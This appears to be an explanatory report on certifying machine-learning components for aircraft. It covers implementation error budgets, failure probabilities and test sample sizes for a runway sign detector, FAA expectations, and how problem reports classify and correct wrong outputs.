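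### An error budget for two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tested their looser definition on two helicopter models, one estimating the aircraft's weight and the other the loads on it. They wanted to avoid two laborious alternatives: repeating every performance test on the target hardware, or reverse-engineering the training framework to rebuild its calculations exactly, which would work for only one version of the framework.

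Their method divides the permitted error between training and implementation. Let g be the true function, f the trained model and f′ the deployed one. For any input, the deployed model's distance from the truth is at most the trained model's distance plus the difference between the two models:

|f′(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |f′(x) − f(x)|.

The same inequality holds for the average error. The weight model had an average error of 0.053 on its output scale, and the designer allowed 0.07, which left 0.017 for the implementation. The researchers repeated this calculation for each performance measure and kept the smallest margin, 0.008 for the weight model and 0.015 for the load model. They then ran the trained and deployed versions of each model on the same inputs, 4,288 for the weight model and 2,000 for the load model, and recorded the largest difference.

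| Number format | Weight model (margin 0.008) | Load model (margin 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007, passed | 0.0000007, passed |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, passed | 0.002, passed |
| bfloat16 (FP32 with its last 16 bits cut off) | 0.02, failed | 0.01, failed |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, passed | 0.002, passed |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, passed | 0.01, failed |
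| 12-bit integer | 0.02, failed | 0.03, failed |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, failed | 0.1, failed |

Two of the load model's failures look wrong, since their reported value of 0.01 is below the margin of 0.015. Valot and colleagues give only one significant digit, so the unrounded values may have been higher, but ordinary rounding would not turn a value above 0.015 into 0.01.

In FP32, the difference was less than one ten-thousandth of either margin. The results for the reduced formats are less directly useful because they come from a Linux server rather than the avionics processor. The researchers tested only a few thousand inputs, so larger differences may be possible, and they leave proving a limit to future work. Both models output a quantity, so neither has a threshold at which a small difference can reverse the answer. The paper extends the method to classifiers and object detectors but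 reports no measurements for either.

### The helicopter weight estimator

The same group later chose exact replication for a new version of the weight model, described in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026). Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so operators make a cautious calculation by adding up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. The model is meant to replace this calculation by estimating the take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, each recorded at 25 moments.

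The team assumed level C and first wrote the software's high-level requirements under DO-178C. The average error had to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, each estimate had to take less than a millisecond, and no intermediate value could overflow. The team then exported the trained model to ONNX, redrew its calculations as a diagram in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from the diagram. An engineer checks the diagram against the ONNX description. The code generator is a qualified tool, so the team does not test the generated code against low-level requirements.

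Some of the original network's functions had no upper limit, which made it impossible to rule out overflow. The team replaced them with clamps, which hold a value between 0 and 1. It then used interval bound propagation, a method that carries the full range of possible inputs through the network, to show that every intermediate value fits its number format. The clamps alter the model's answers, and Valot and colleagues note that the model may need further training to meet its accuracy requirement again. Comparing the implementation with the trained model is therefore meaningful only if the trained model already contains the clamps.

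The team built the software in nine configurations, using two processors, several compilers and different number formats. In eight of them, the deployed model's output was identical to the trained model's for every input in the test set. The ninth used fused multiply-add instructions, and disabling them with a compiler option restored the match. In DO-178C's terms this is a fault, and it was easy to correct because it came from a single setting. The team would probably have accepted the difference under its earlier method.

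Five of the eight matches used 16-bit integers or a compiler option that enforces strict arithmetic. An integer program is very unlikely to match an FP32 model bit for bit, so the integer code was presumably compared with an integer version of the trained model. If so, those matches show that the code reproduces the quantised model, but the team still has to check how quantisation affected accuracy.

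On the test set, the trained model's average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight. Because the deployed model's outputs matched the trained model's, the team claimed the same average error for the deployed model without measuring it again. Any configuration whose outputs don't match would need its own measurement or an error budget.

The weight-estimator team stores the parameters in a separate data file, so it can retrain the model without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled this out for level D software because of the verification it would need. The weight-estimator team limits the size of the parameters so that no file within the limit can cause overflow, and it tests accuracy statistically. The limit meets part of the objection, but a new file can still make the estimates worse, so each one needs a new accuracy test.

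### Graphics processors and custom chips

Image networks need far more computation than the weight estimator, and faster hardware is harder to inspect. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) followed an interim version of ARP6983 for a ground-based camera system that detects intruding drones. They began with C code for an ordinary processor. The code closely resembled the network's description and behaved like the trained model in tests, but it was too slow. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic halved the time for one of the heaviest calculations, but the code was still too slow.

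On a graphics processor, one layer ran in about 7% of its former time. Switching from FP32 to FP16 then cut the time for the whole network from 20 to 15 milliseconds. However, the code relied on cuBLAS, a closed-source library from the chip's maker, Nvidia, so nobody outside the company could trace the multiplications to the model description. Belcaid and colleagues wrote their own replacement, which was slower but fast enough, though they could still trace the computation only as far as Nvidia's drivers. They give no detection rate for the FP16 version, so the experiment does not show how the switch affected the number of missed drones.

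Gauffriau and colleagues met the same obstacle when they ran a small network on an Nvidia processor and compared it with a PyTorch version on 100 random inputs. The average difference was about 10⁻⁷, but they could not remove it because they could not find out which convolution algorithm PyTorch was using. Timing was less consistent, ranging from 16 to 54 milliseconds over ten runs. A detector also fails if it gives the right answer after the aircraft has passed the sign, so engineers need a reliable upper limit on the time. Gauffriau and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee one for these processors.

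An FPGA gives the designers more control, and DO-254 covers the circuits they configure. Compilers can still obscure what happens to the model. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues abandoned TVM, the compiler their accelerator originally depended on, because it transforms the network so many times that engineers struggle to trace the result. Their own compiler saves a separate file after each step, along with the expected output, so a reviewer can find the step where a matrix went wrong. They have run a small network in simulators, an early stage for an airborne product.

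### What structural coverage can show

In DO-178C, structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Its simplest form counts executed instructions, and stricter forms count the outcomes of each decision. It helps reveal code that implements no requirement and requirements that no test checks. For instance, if testers of the altitude display never switch off the main sensor, the coverage report will list the multiplication for the backup sensor as unexecuted.

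A neural network has few such branches. Its code is mostly loops that multiply and add, so one input can exercise all of it. Setting every parameter to zero would make the detector useless, but that input would still give full coverage.

Coverage remains useful for the code around those loops. The weight estimator includes rules that mark an output as invalid when the inputs fall outside the ODD. If every test uses a normal flight, the tests never run the branch for invalid inputs and miss any mistake in it. Coverage analysis would reveal that gap. It can also expose leftover functions from a general-purpose library that the network never calls. Full coverage supports the claim that the tests have reached all the code, but showing that the code implements the right network requires comparing outputs.

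### Checking the whole after integration

That comparison has to include the integrated system, because checking each item separately is not enough. Gauffriau and colleagues describe a design in which two items each process half of an image to save time. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so each item also needs a strip of the other half along the seam. If the engineers replace this strip with zeros, both items can pass tests against their own descriptions, yet the combined network may miss a sign that crosses the seam.

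Faults can also arise when items exchange data. One item might send numbers in steps of 1/128 to another that reads them as steps of 1/100, or a processor might collect the FPGA's result before it is ready and use the values from the previous image. In either case, the code on each side can be correct by its own specification.

The remedy is to run the same inputs through the trained model and the fully assembled system and compare the outputs. The inputs should include images whose scores lie close to the threshold, where rounding can change the result, and extreme values that might cause overflow. Testing the items separately still helps locate the cause when the final outputs differ. The weight estimator's whole model is inside one software item, so testing that item on the target processor was enough, and the model needed no separate integration step.

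A match applies only to the configuration the team tested. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the hardware or the development environment. The weight estimator's ninth configuration shows that this analysis is reasonable even after a change as small as a compiler option.

### A flipped bit in a stored parameter

A deployed model can also change without anyone making a mistake, because radiation can flip a bit in the memory that holds its parameters. The effect depends on which bit flips. In FP32, flipping the last bit of the value 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably overwhelm every other number in the calculation.

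If a hardware fault corrupts the parameters in memory, that is a random hardware failure. It affects one aircraft at a time, and reloading the parameters repairs it. A mistake in exporting the parameters is a development error, even though the damage in memory may look the same. For example, training computers usually store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from some avionics processors. If an engineer forgets to reverse them, a parameter of 1.0 becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is practically zero. Every aircraft then carries the same wrong values, and reloading the file does not correct them.

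The weight-estimator team protects the parameters with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data. The team calculates it before converting the parameters to the aircraft's binary format, and the on-board computer checks it at power-on, before the model runs. If a bit flips later in the flight, this check would not detect it until the next power-on. The safety assessment should determine whether the designers need to add repeated checks or error-correcting memory, and leaving out a protection it requires would be a development error.

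Redundancy also helps. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, a monitor compares the outputs of two dissimilar networks, which are required to have different hardware, programming languages and developers. If the networks report different signs, or if the boxes they draw around the sign overlap too little, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The developers set the required overlap at 32% of the boxes' combined area to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A flipped bit that moves a box slightly would go undetected, but if it made one network report the wrong sign, the monitor would mark the output as invalid and the crew would get no alert instead of a misleading one.

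Comparing two identical units can help an investigator tell a hardware fault from a fault in the software or parameters. If both units receive the same image and only one misses the sign, a hardware fault is more likely, because a fault in their shared software or parameters would normally affect both.

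## Giving a learned component a failure probability

The sign detector in the braking system may miss one image in ten and still meet its requirement. To derive this limit from the safety objective for the whole alert, Pai gives the detector a probability of failure. Certification engineers assign such probabilities to hardware but not to software.

A frozen network's failures are systematic, like those of ordinary software, but the images it receives arrive by chance, so it can still have a failure probability. If a sign detector always misses signs behind a certain kind of glare, and one sign image in fifty has that glare, the detector misses at least one sign image in fifty.

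### The older dispute about software

Engineers argued about whether to give software a failure probability long before aviation took up machine learning. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The standard's reason is that the methods of predicting software reliability available when the committee wrote it did not give trustworthy results. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does accept statistical methods.

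Daniels and Tudor agree with DO-178C. Many reliability models treat the runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of trials that each either succeed or fail, with the same probability of success every time. Daniels and Tudor object that for most programs this probability does not stay the same. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

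Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples misuse the statistics. The runs of the counter program are not independent, because each one changes the state in which the next one starts. Resetting the memory before every run would make them independent. In the leap-year case the date is an input, and four years without a 29 February provide no evidence of how the program handles one. An engineer who applied the statistics correctly would not have claimed high confidence in either program.

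*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the conditions for using the rules. The software's operation must be a Bernoulli process or its continuous-time counterpart, a Poisson process. Testers must notice every failure and report no false ones. Inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record, "not merely similar; but identical". Hidden inputs make this hard to establish. In one assessment, the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on satellite navigation. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

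Both sides accept that the mathematics is invalid when its conditions are not met, and they differ mainly on how often real software meets them. Daniels and Tudor allow an exception for a simple safety interlock that keeps no state from one run to the next.

The sign detector partly fits that exception. It is a feedforward network with frozen parameters, and Pai points out that its response depends only on the current image, so nothing like the counter can build up inside it. The leap-year example is harder to dismiss, because an airport may put up new signs or have its first snow in years. An image network also has many potential hidden inputs, since any part of the background may affect the answer.

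### Pai's objection to EASA

In August 2023, Pai told the system-safety mailing list that members of the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee were divided over whether an ML model has failure modes and failure rates, as engineers had earlier been over conventional software. EASA's proposed Issue 02 accepted both ideas for ML models. Pai thought this contradicted the agency's position that software has neither.

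The contradiction is real if EASA means that software cannot have a failure rate, because the model is software once it is on the aircraft. An ordinary bug, such as the one in the altitude display, also causes failures with some frequency.

EASA could defend a narrower position, based on DO-178C's practical reason. Developers of ordinary software correct every dangerous bug they find, so any remaining failure rate should be too small to measure. Developers of a detector expect wrong outputs to remain after all their corrections, often at rates that a few thousand images can reveal. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Such grounds can easily support a claimed miss rate of one in ten, but not a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This difference would justify treating the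 two kinds of software differently in practice, but not saying that only one of them has a failure rate.

Two years later, Pai expected regulators to require quantitative safety objectives for learned components. He noted that the available guidance did not explain how to turn such an objective into a requirement on a model, and he proposed a method.

### A probability from fixed answers

The method needs a definition of failure probability that suits a deterministic model. Let P(x) be the probability that input x turns up in service. Let w(x) be 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability of failure is

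P(failure) = Σ w(x) P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. It is the share of wrong answers in an endless sequence of inputs drawn from P. The values of w never change, so chance enters only through P.

Suppose, for example, that only four kinds of sign image exist and that the model gives the same answer for every image of the same kind.

| Kind of image | Model's answer | Frequency at airport A | Frequency at airport B |
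|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | Right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Wet daylight | Right | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Dry dusk | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Wet dusk | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The probability of failure is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10 at airport A and 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 at airport B, although both use the same parameters. A failure probability therefore describes a model in a particular environment, and engineers cannot apply it to another airport without checking the frequencies. Pai acknowledges that data drift causes a similar problem over time, so the probability holds only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

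Pai then proves that this probability equals the generalisation error under the zero-one loss, which scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The generalisation error is the expected loss over all pairs of an input x and its right answer y:

R = Σ L(f(x), y) P(x, y).

Under the zero-one loss, L is simply w(x), so

R = Σ w(x) P(x, y).

For each x, the probabilities P(x, y) over all possible answers y add up to P(x). This leaves

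R = Σ w(x) P(x) = P(failure).

The proof assumes that each input has one right answer. This assumption fails if, for example, heavy glare makes a No Entry sign and a plain red board produce the same image, because whether "no sign" is wrong then depends on which object was there. The expected loss is still the probability of a wrong answer, but analysts have to sum over pairs of images and objects instead of images alone.

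The result also depends on the loss function. The helicopter weight estimator had an average error of 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, which measures the size of its errors, not their probability. Someone would have to decide how large an error counts as wrong before giving that model a failure probability. Pai leaves models that output quantities to future work.

For the sign detector, the sum must cover only images that contain a sign, because signs are so rare that a model that never detects anything would otherwise score well. Pai avoids this problem by limiting his analysis to taxiing scenes that include a sign.

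### From the safety objective to one image

With this definition, Pai can put the learned component into the fault tree for a malfunctioning alert. An alert may be missing because of the flight warning system, the braking controller or the ML constituent. One objection is that fault trees conventionally give probabilities only to hardware failures. Pai answers that the arithmetic works for any probability, and that the definition provides one for wrong outputs. He adds that he uses the tree to set requirements, not to show that the detector meets them.

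The probability Pai calculates covers only the network's misses, so the developers still need conventional development assurance for the code that counts the detections.

Dmitriev and colleagues set the constituent's share of the safety objective at 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight from missed signs. They assumed two No Entry signs per flight, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in. With an average flight of four hours, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. That is a tenth of the 10⁻³ associated with a minor failure condition, leaving the rest for other causes.

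Since the confirmation logic needs 6 detections in 12 images, 7 misses block the confirmation. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the 12 outcomes are independent and p is the same for each, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

P(not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. Pai's paper prints the last exponent as n − 1 instead of n − i. With the printed exponent and p = 0.1, the formula gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about half the correct value. This is only a misprint, since Pai's later figure of 0.124 follows from the correct formula. The printed formula would give about 0.144.

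For p = 0.1, the terms are:

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶
- 9 to 12 misses together: 1.7 × 10⁻⁷

The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. A detector that misses one image in ten therefore leaves a comfortable margin, provided the misses are independent.

The threshold of six is a choice, and the permitted miss rate depends on it.

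| Detections required out of 12 | P(not confirmed) at p = 0.1 | Highest p that meets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.173 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.124 |
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.083 |

Pai solves the equation with a graph and gives a range of about 0.087 to 0.177 for these three thresholds. If the lower end is for the threshold of seven and the upper end is for the threshold of five, both values are slightly too high, because the probability of an unconfirmed sign would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, respectively.

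The earlier study has a larger problem. Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of five and used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for rare events, to set the permitted miss rate at 0.19. Pai considers the justification weak. For that threshold and miss rate, the same binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective per sign.

Requiring five detections instead of six allows for a worse detector but makes false alerts more likely. Suppose the detector mistakes another red sign for a No Entry sign in 10% of images, again independently. The probability that the logic falsely confirms a sign is then 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ with a threshold of six and 4.3 × 10⁻³, eight times as high, with a threshold of five. Pai assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, and he concedes that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

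Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" for each group of twelve images. He adds the average number of misses, 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, to the standard deviation, √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 1.04, and divides the sum by 12 to get 0.187. This figure is hard to use as a limit on every group, because a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would miss three or more images, a ratio of at least 0.25, in about 11% of groups. Nearly all of those signs would still receive a confirmation.

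### A generalisation limit and 26,393 samples

A value of p just under 0.1239 meets the objective exactly, and Pai rounds this up to 0.124. The miss rate on sign images is the generalisation error under the zero-one loss, so he requires a generalisation error of at most 0.124. Rounding a safety limit up is unwise in principle, but it hardly matters here because the probability of an unconfirmed sign at 0.124 is 2.02 × 10⁻⁴.

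The requirements now contain two limits for what looks like the same quantity. The detector's probability of missing a sign in an image must not exceed 0.1, and its generalisation error must not exceed 0.124. Taken literally, the first limit makes the second unnecessary. They make more sense together if 0.1 limits the miss rate that the team measures in testing and 0.124 limits the true rate in service, which nobody can observe directly. Pai supports this reading with a further requirement that sets 0.1 as the highest false negative rate "in test".

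The gap between the limits allows for bad luck in the choice of test images. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can mislead the team. For η independent samples, a tolerance ε and an accepted probability δ of exceeding that tolerance, the team needs

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets δ at 0.001. For ε he takes half the gap between the two limits, (0.124 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.012, as a safety margin. Then

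η ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288 = 26,392.02,

so the team needs 26,393 samples. With the unrounded limit, the requirement would be about 26,700.

If the detector misses 10% of these images, the team can conclude that its true miss rate is at most 11.2%. The procedure used to reach this bound errs by more than the tolerance at most once in a thousand times. At a miss rate of 11.2%, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, roughly half the objective.

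Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, but this generality requires a large sample. Pai suggests the normal approximation as an alternative where its assumptions hold. It would need only about 6,800 samples for a miss rate near 0.1. Under either method, halving the tolerance to 0.006 quadruples the required sample size.

The samples also have to be independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. If the team can count only one image from each approach to a sign, 26,393 samples require 26,393 approaches.

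### Twelve images that fail together

The binomial formula has the same weakness. In the 1.2 seconds that the twelve images cover, the sign, the light and the wet concrete hardly change. If glare hides the sign in the first image, it will probably hide it in the second.

In the worst case, all twelve images succeed or fail together. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1 then fails to confirm one sign in ten. That is 0.1 / 0.0002 = 500 times the objective, even though the detector meets its limit for single images. If misses were independent, the probability of missing all twelve images would be 10⁻¹².

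Much less dependence is enough to exceed the objective. The earlier detector misses about 8.5% of sign images on average but 60% at wet dusk, which makes up 1% of taxiing. If the twelve images are independent given the conditions, the probability of seven or more misses at wet dusk is about 0.67. Wet dusk alone therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.67, or 0.0067 per sign, 33 times the objective. The other 99% of taxiing contributes almost nothing.

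Collecting more images would not help much. If errors were independent between images, a longer sequence would quickly make a missed sign very unlikely, but when glare lasts for the whole approach, the component repeats the same mistake on the extra images. Pai mentions longer or multiple sequences as a topic for future work, and they would be useful only to the extent that the view changes between images.

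Pai raises the independence problem himself and accepts that the condition "is not met". He replies that he uses the binomial model only to write the requirements, and that the team must verify them by testing the finished constituent on real, dependent image sequences. He also argues that random behaviour lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, so requirements derived from random behaviour describe the worst tolerable case.

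The second argument fails because random behaviour is not the worst case that the per-image limit permits. The detector whose twelve images fail together is also between perfect and useless, and it meets the limit of 0.1 per image but misses the objective by a factor of 500.

The first argument is sound, but it depends on a different requirement. The first item in Pai's list is the objective that the probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the team verifies this requirement directly on whole approaches, dependence between the images no longer matters, because the test counts unconfirmed signs rather than missed images. The limit of 0.1 per image is then a target for training the network, and meeting it does not show that the alert is safe enough.

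### Fifteen thousand signs without a failure

Testing the objective directly takes a lot of signs. Treat each approach to a sign as one trial, which succeeds if the constituent confirms the sign. If the true probability of failure were exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of N independent successes in a row would be (1 − 0.0002)ᴺ. To support the objective at 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

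N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) = 14,977.2,

which means 14,978 encounters, or roughly 15,000. This agrees with Ladkin and Littlewood, whose table asks for 30,000 failure-free demands to support a probability of 10⁻⁴ at the same confidence. At 99% confidence the team would need about 23,000.

A good detector may well fail this test. If its misses are independent and its probability of failing to confirm a sign is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective, it still has only a 47% chance of getting through 14,978 encounters without a failure. The team could plan from the start to allow one failure, but it would then need about 23,700 encounters.

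At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters take about 7,500 flights. An airline fleet could record that many in a few months, and the team could replay the recordings through the finished system. But fifty approaches to the same sign in the same rain are not fifty independent trials, and the recordings need the same mix of airports, seasons and lighting that the system will meet in service.

Daniels and Tudor add that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier results. Every retraining of a learned component is such a change.

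Ladkin and Littlewood's condition that testers notice every failure is also hard to meet here. A missed sign produces no output, so somebody has to know from another source that the sign was there. A single unnoticed failure would invalidate the claim of a failure-free record.

Even so, this is a feasible programme for a minor failure condition, and it becomes much harder as the severity rises. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures for continuously operating software, it takes 300,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a year. The same fleet would need a century to show a rate below 10⁻⁷, the limit for a hazardous condition. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 goes no higher than level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions. This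 ceiling is close to the point where direct measurement stops being practical, though the committee did not give that as its reason.

### What the FAA wants applicants to measure

The FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished model than the draft standard does. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Pai's probability makes sense only for learned AI, because a model that keeps changing has no fixed set of wrong answers to add up.

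The FAA concludes that existing guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned AI because training breaks the links between higher-level and lower-level requirements. It also expects problems with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences, because they may be unable to identify a model's anomalous behaviour in advance. It suggests extensive stress testing of the item, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft to analyse failures.

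Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, report that the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model to industry. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column gives illustrative examples for the sign detector.

| Characteristic | What it describes | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Share of labelled images with the right answer |
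| Behaviour | Intended outputs inside the ODD and unintended ones outside it | Results on ordinary images and on conditions the ODD excludes |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Estimated miss rate, compared with 0.124 |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Sample size and the probability that the estimate is too far out |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes slightly | Detections lost when the image becomes a little darker |
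| Data completeness | Coverage of the valid input values | Images for each important combination of light and weather |

Expected error is close to Pai's generalisation error, and the level of confidence corresponds roughly to his use of Hoeffding's inequality. An applicant could therefore use his method for some of the numbers. But all six characteristics describe the model, and an applicant could satisfy them with tests on single images. Only tests of the system would then reveal that twelve images could fail together.

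The FAA's concern that ARP6983/ED-324 emphasises process over such measurements is reasonable for the sign detector. A team can plan its data collection, check its labels and document its training, as learning assurance requires, and still not know whether the detector misses 9% or 12% of images until it counts the misses.

The usual reason for relying on process is that nobody can measure very small probabilities. This reason is weaker for a level D detector, whose miss rate is large enough to measure. It is stronger at higher levels, where there are never enough test flights, although even there process cannot remove all generalisation error. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still calls the verification of learned subsystems in safety-critical use an open question. The 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical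 Airborne Systems* also calls for better methods of managing uncertainty in models and new standards specific to AI.

Measurement depends on how the test data were produced. If the annotators overlook the same faint signs as the network, the FAA's expected error will come out too low, and a larger sample labelled by the same people will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

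## Classifying and correcting a wrong output found in test or service

A detector can miss a No Entry sign because a memory chip failed, because an engineer copied the network wrongly, because somebody mislabelled the training images, or because no detector of its kind finds every sign. The remedy depends on the cause, since replacing a unit does not correct bad labels and retraining the network does not repair a memory chip.

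### Six checks in order

The standards and studies cover separate parts of such an investigation. The sequence below combines them, starting with the quickest checks.

1. Replay the recorded image on the unit that missed the sign and on a second unit of the same build. If only the first unit misses it, suspect a hardware fault, which SAE International and EUROCAE treat as random. If both miss it, the cause is systematic. If neither does, the cause stays open, because a brief memory upset, a timing fault or an unrecorded input could each explain the miss.
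2. Run the image through the reference model, which is the trained model on the training computer. If the reference model finds the sign, suspect an implementation error, unless the difference is within an agreed error budget like that of Valot and colleagues. Start from the raw camera image. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, warn that verified properties may no longer hold if the aircraft prepares its images differently.
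3. Compare the conditions with the ODD. If they lie outside it but aircraft meet them in normal service, the mistake is in the requirements or the ODD. Pai attributes failures on abnormal inputs to this cause.
4. Check the expected answer. If the label is wrong, the detector may have been right, and the mistake is a data error. EASA lists the correctness of training and verification data among the main challenges for its guidance. In service there is no label, so the investigator needs an airport map or a crew report.
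5. Compare the incidence of such misses with the tolerated rate. A rate above the limit is insufficient performance, the event that Pai adds to the fault tree.
6. Search for similar images that fail together, using small divisions of the ODD such as the µODDs from the car industry. A cluster may lead back to a gap in the data or a poor requirement. If it leads to no mistake, the model's performance in that condition may still be insufficient. A miss that belongs to no cluster, at a rate within the limit, is tolerated residual error.

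An investigator may find both insufficient performance and a data error, because the first concerns the rate of wrong outputs and the second concerns their cause. The investigation continues even if the rate is acceptable at the fifth check, because wrong outputs can be clustered even when the average rate is acceptable.

### An 8% average that hides low sun

Suppose a detector that may miss at most 10% of signs misses one in low sun during testing. Two units and the reference model all repeat the miss, the ODD includes low sun, and the label is correct. The detector missed 800 of the 10,000 sign images in the test set, or 8%, so it meets its limit. The investigator then groups the images by the position of the sun.

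| Condition | Sign images | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All other conditions | 9,800 | 680 | 6.9% |
| Total | 10,000 | 800 | 8.0% |

If low sun made no difference, about 16 of the 200 images would be misses. Chance does not explain 120 misses, even allowing for the images not being independent, since they come from perhaps 17 approaches. Weaker patterns need more care, because a team that tests 100 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about five to look unusual by chance. New recordings would show which patterns are real.

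The average understates the effect on the alert. As in the wet-dusk example, a miss rate of 60% leaves about 67% of the affected signs unconfirmed. Low sun contributes 0.02 × 0.67 ≈ 0.013 unconfirmed signs per sign encountered, which is 67 times the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The constituent's performance is insufficient because it meets its limit for single images but exceeds the one for whole signs.

The cause may still be a development error. If the team collected too few low-sun images for training, it made a data error. If the requirements limited only the average miss rate and nobody checked whole approaches, the team also made a requirements error. But if the team collected the right images and wrote sound requirements, the investigator records insufficient performance without a development error.

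### Open problem reports

Conventional projects track known defects with problem reports, under guidance such as EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020). The FAA's counterpart is AC 20-189, *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), and the two authorities harmonised the technical content.

A problem report records anomalous behaviour, a departure from the development plans and standards, or a deficiency in the project's documents and data. Engineers classify the problem, resolve it and close the report after a formal review. If the report is not closed when the authority approves the product, it is an open problem report, even if the engineers have corrected the problem and verified the correction.

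Each report receives the highest class that applies:

- "Significant" reports concern problems that could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition, or affect compliance with the operating rules.
- "Functional" reports concern other problems that could affect a function.
- "Process" reports concern departures from the process that cannot affect safety or function.
- "Life-cycle data" reports concern deficiencies in documents or other project data.

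Suppose the altitude display's engineers discover the needless multiplication shortly before approval. Their problem report is significant because the analysts classified misleading altitude as hazardous. In it, the engineers name the affected software, describe the problem and record that it occurs after the main sensor stops working. They must also determine the technical cause. They have to correct the code before approval unless they can show that some mitigation makes the effect acceptable.

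Most of these entries apply to a model too. A report on the low-sun misses could identify the model version and the test set, give the count of 120 misses in 200 images, define low sun by the sun's elevation and direction, and list any restriction on use. The technical cause is harder to supply. The team may only be able to write that the training set contains few low-sun images and that they suspect this is the reason.

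Filing one report for each cluster of misses avoids having to file either hundreds of reports or none. The scattered misses outside the clusters are already counted in the measured miss rate, which the safety analysts use.

In one example in its guidance, EASA rules out the "process" class for a process deficiency that leaves a requirement only partly verified, because the effect on safety or function is undetermined. The same reasoning would apply if a team discovered that neighbouring video frames had ended up in both the training set and the test set. The true miss rate would be unknown, so the mix-up would be a functional or significant problem.

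EASA's guidance applies to equipment that could contribute to a major or worse failure condition. It would cover a level C version of the sign detector that also brakes, but not the alert-only version, whose failure conditions are minor. A supplier of the braking version could not assume that the crew will notice a missed sign, because EASA allows a mitigation that another party controls to count only if the supplier has validated it with that party.

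Problems found after approval go through the same process, and the organisation must also correct any systemic weakness that caused them. For example, if annotators overlooked faint signs in one dataset, the team should check the other datasets those annotators labelled.

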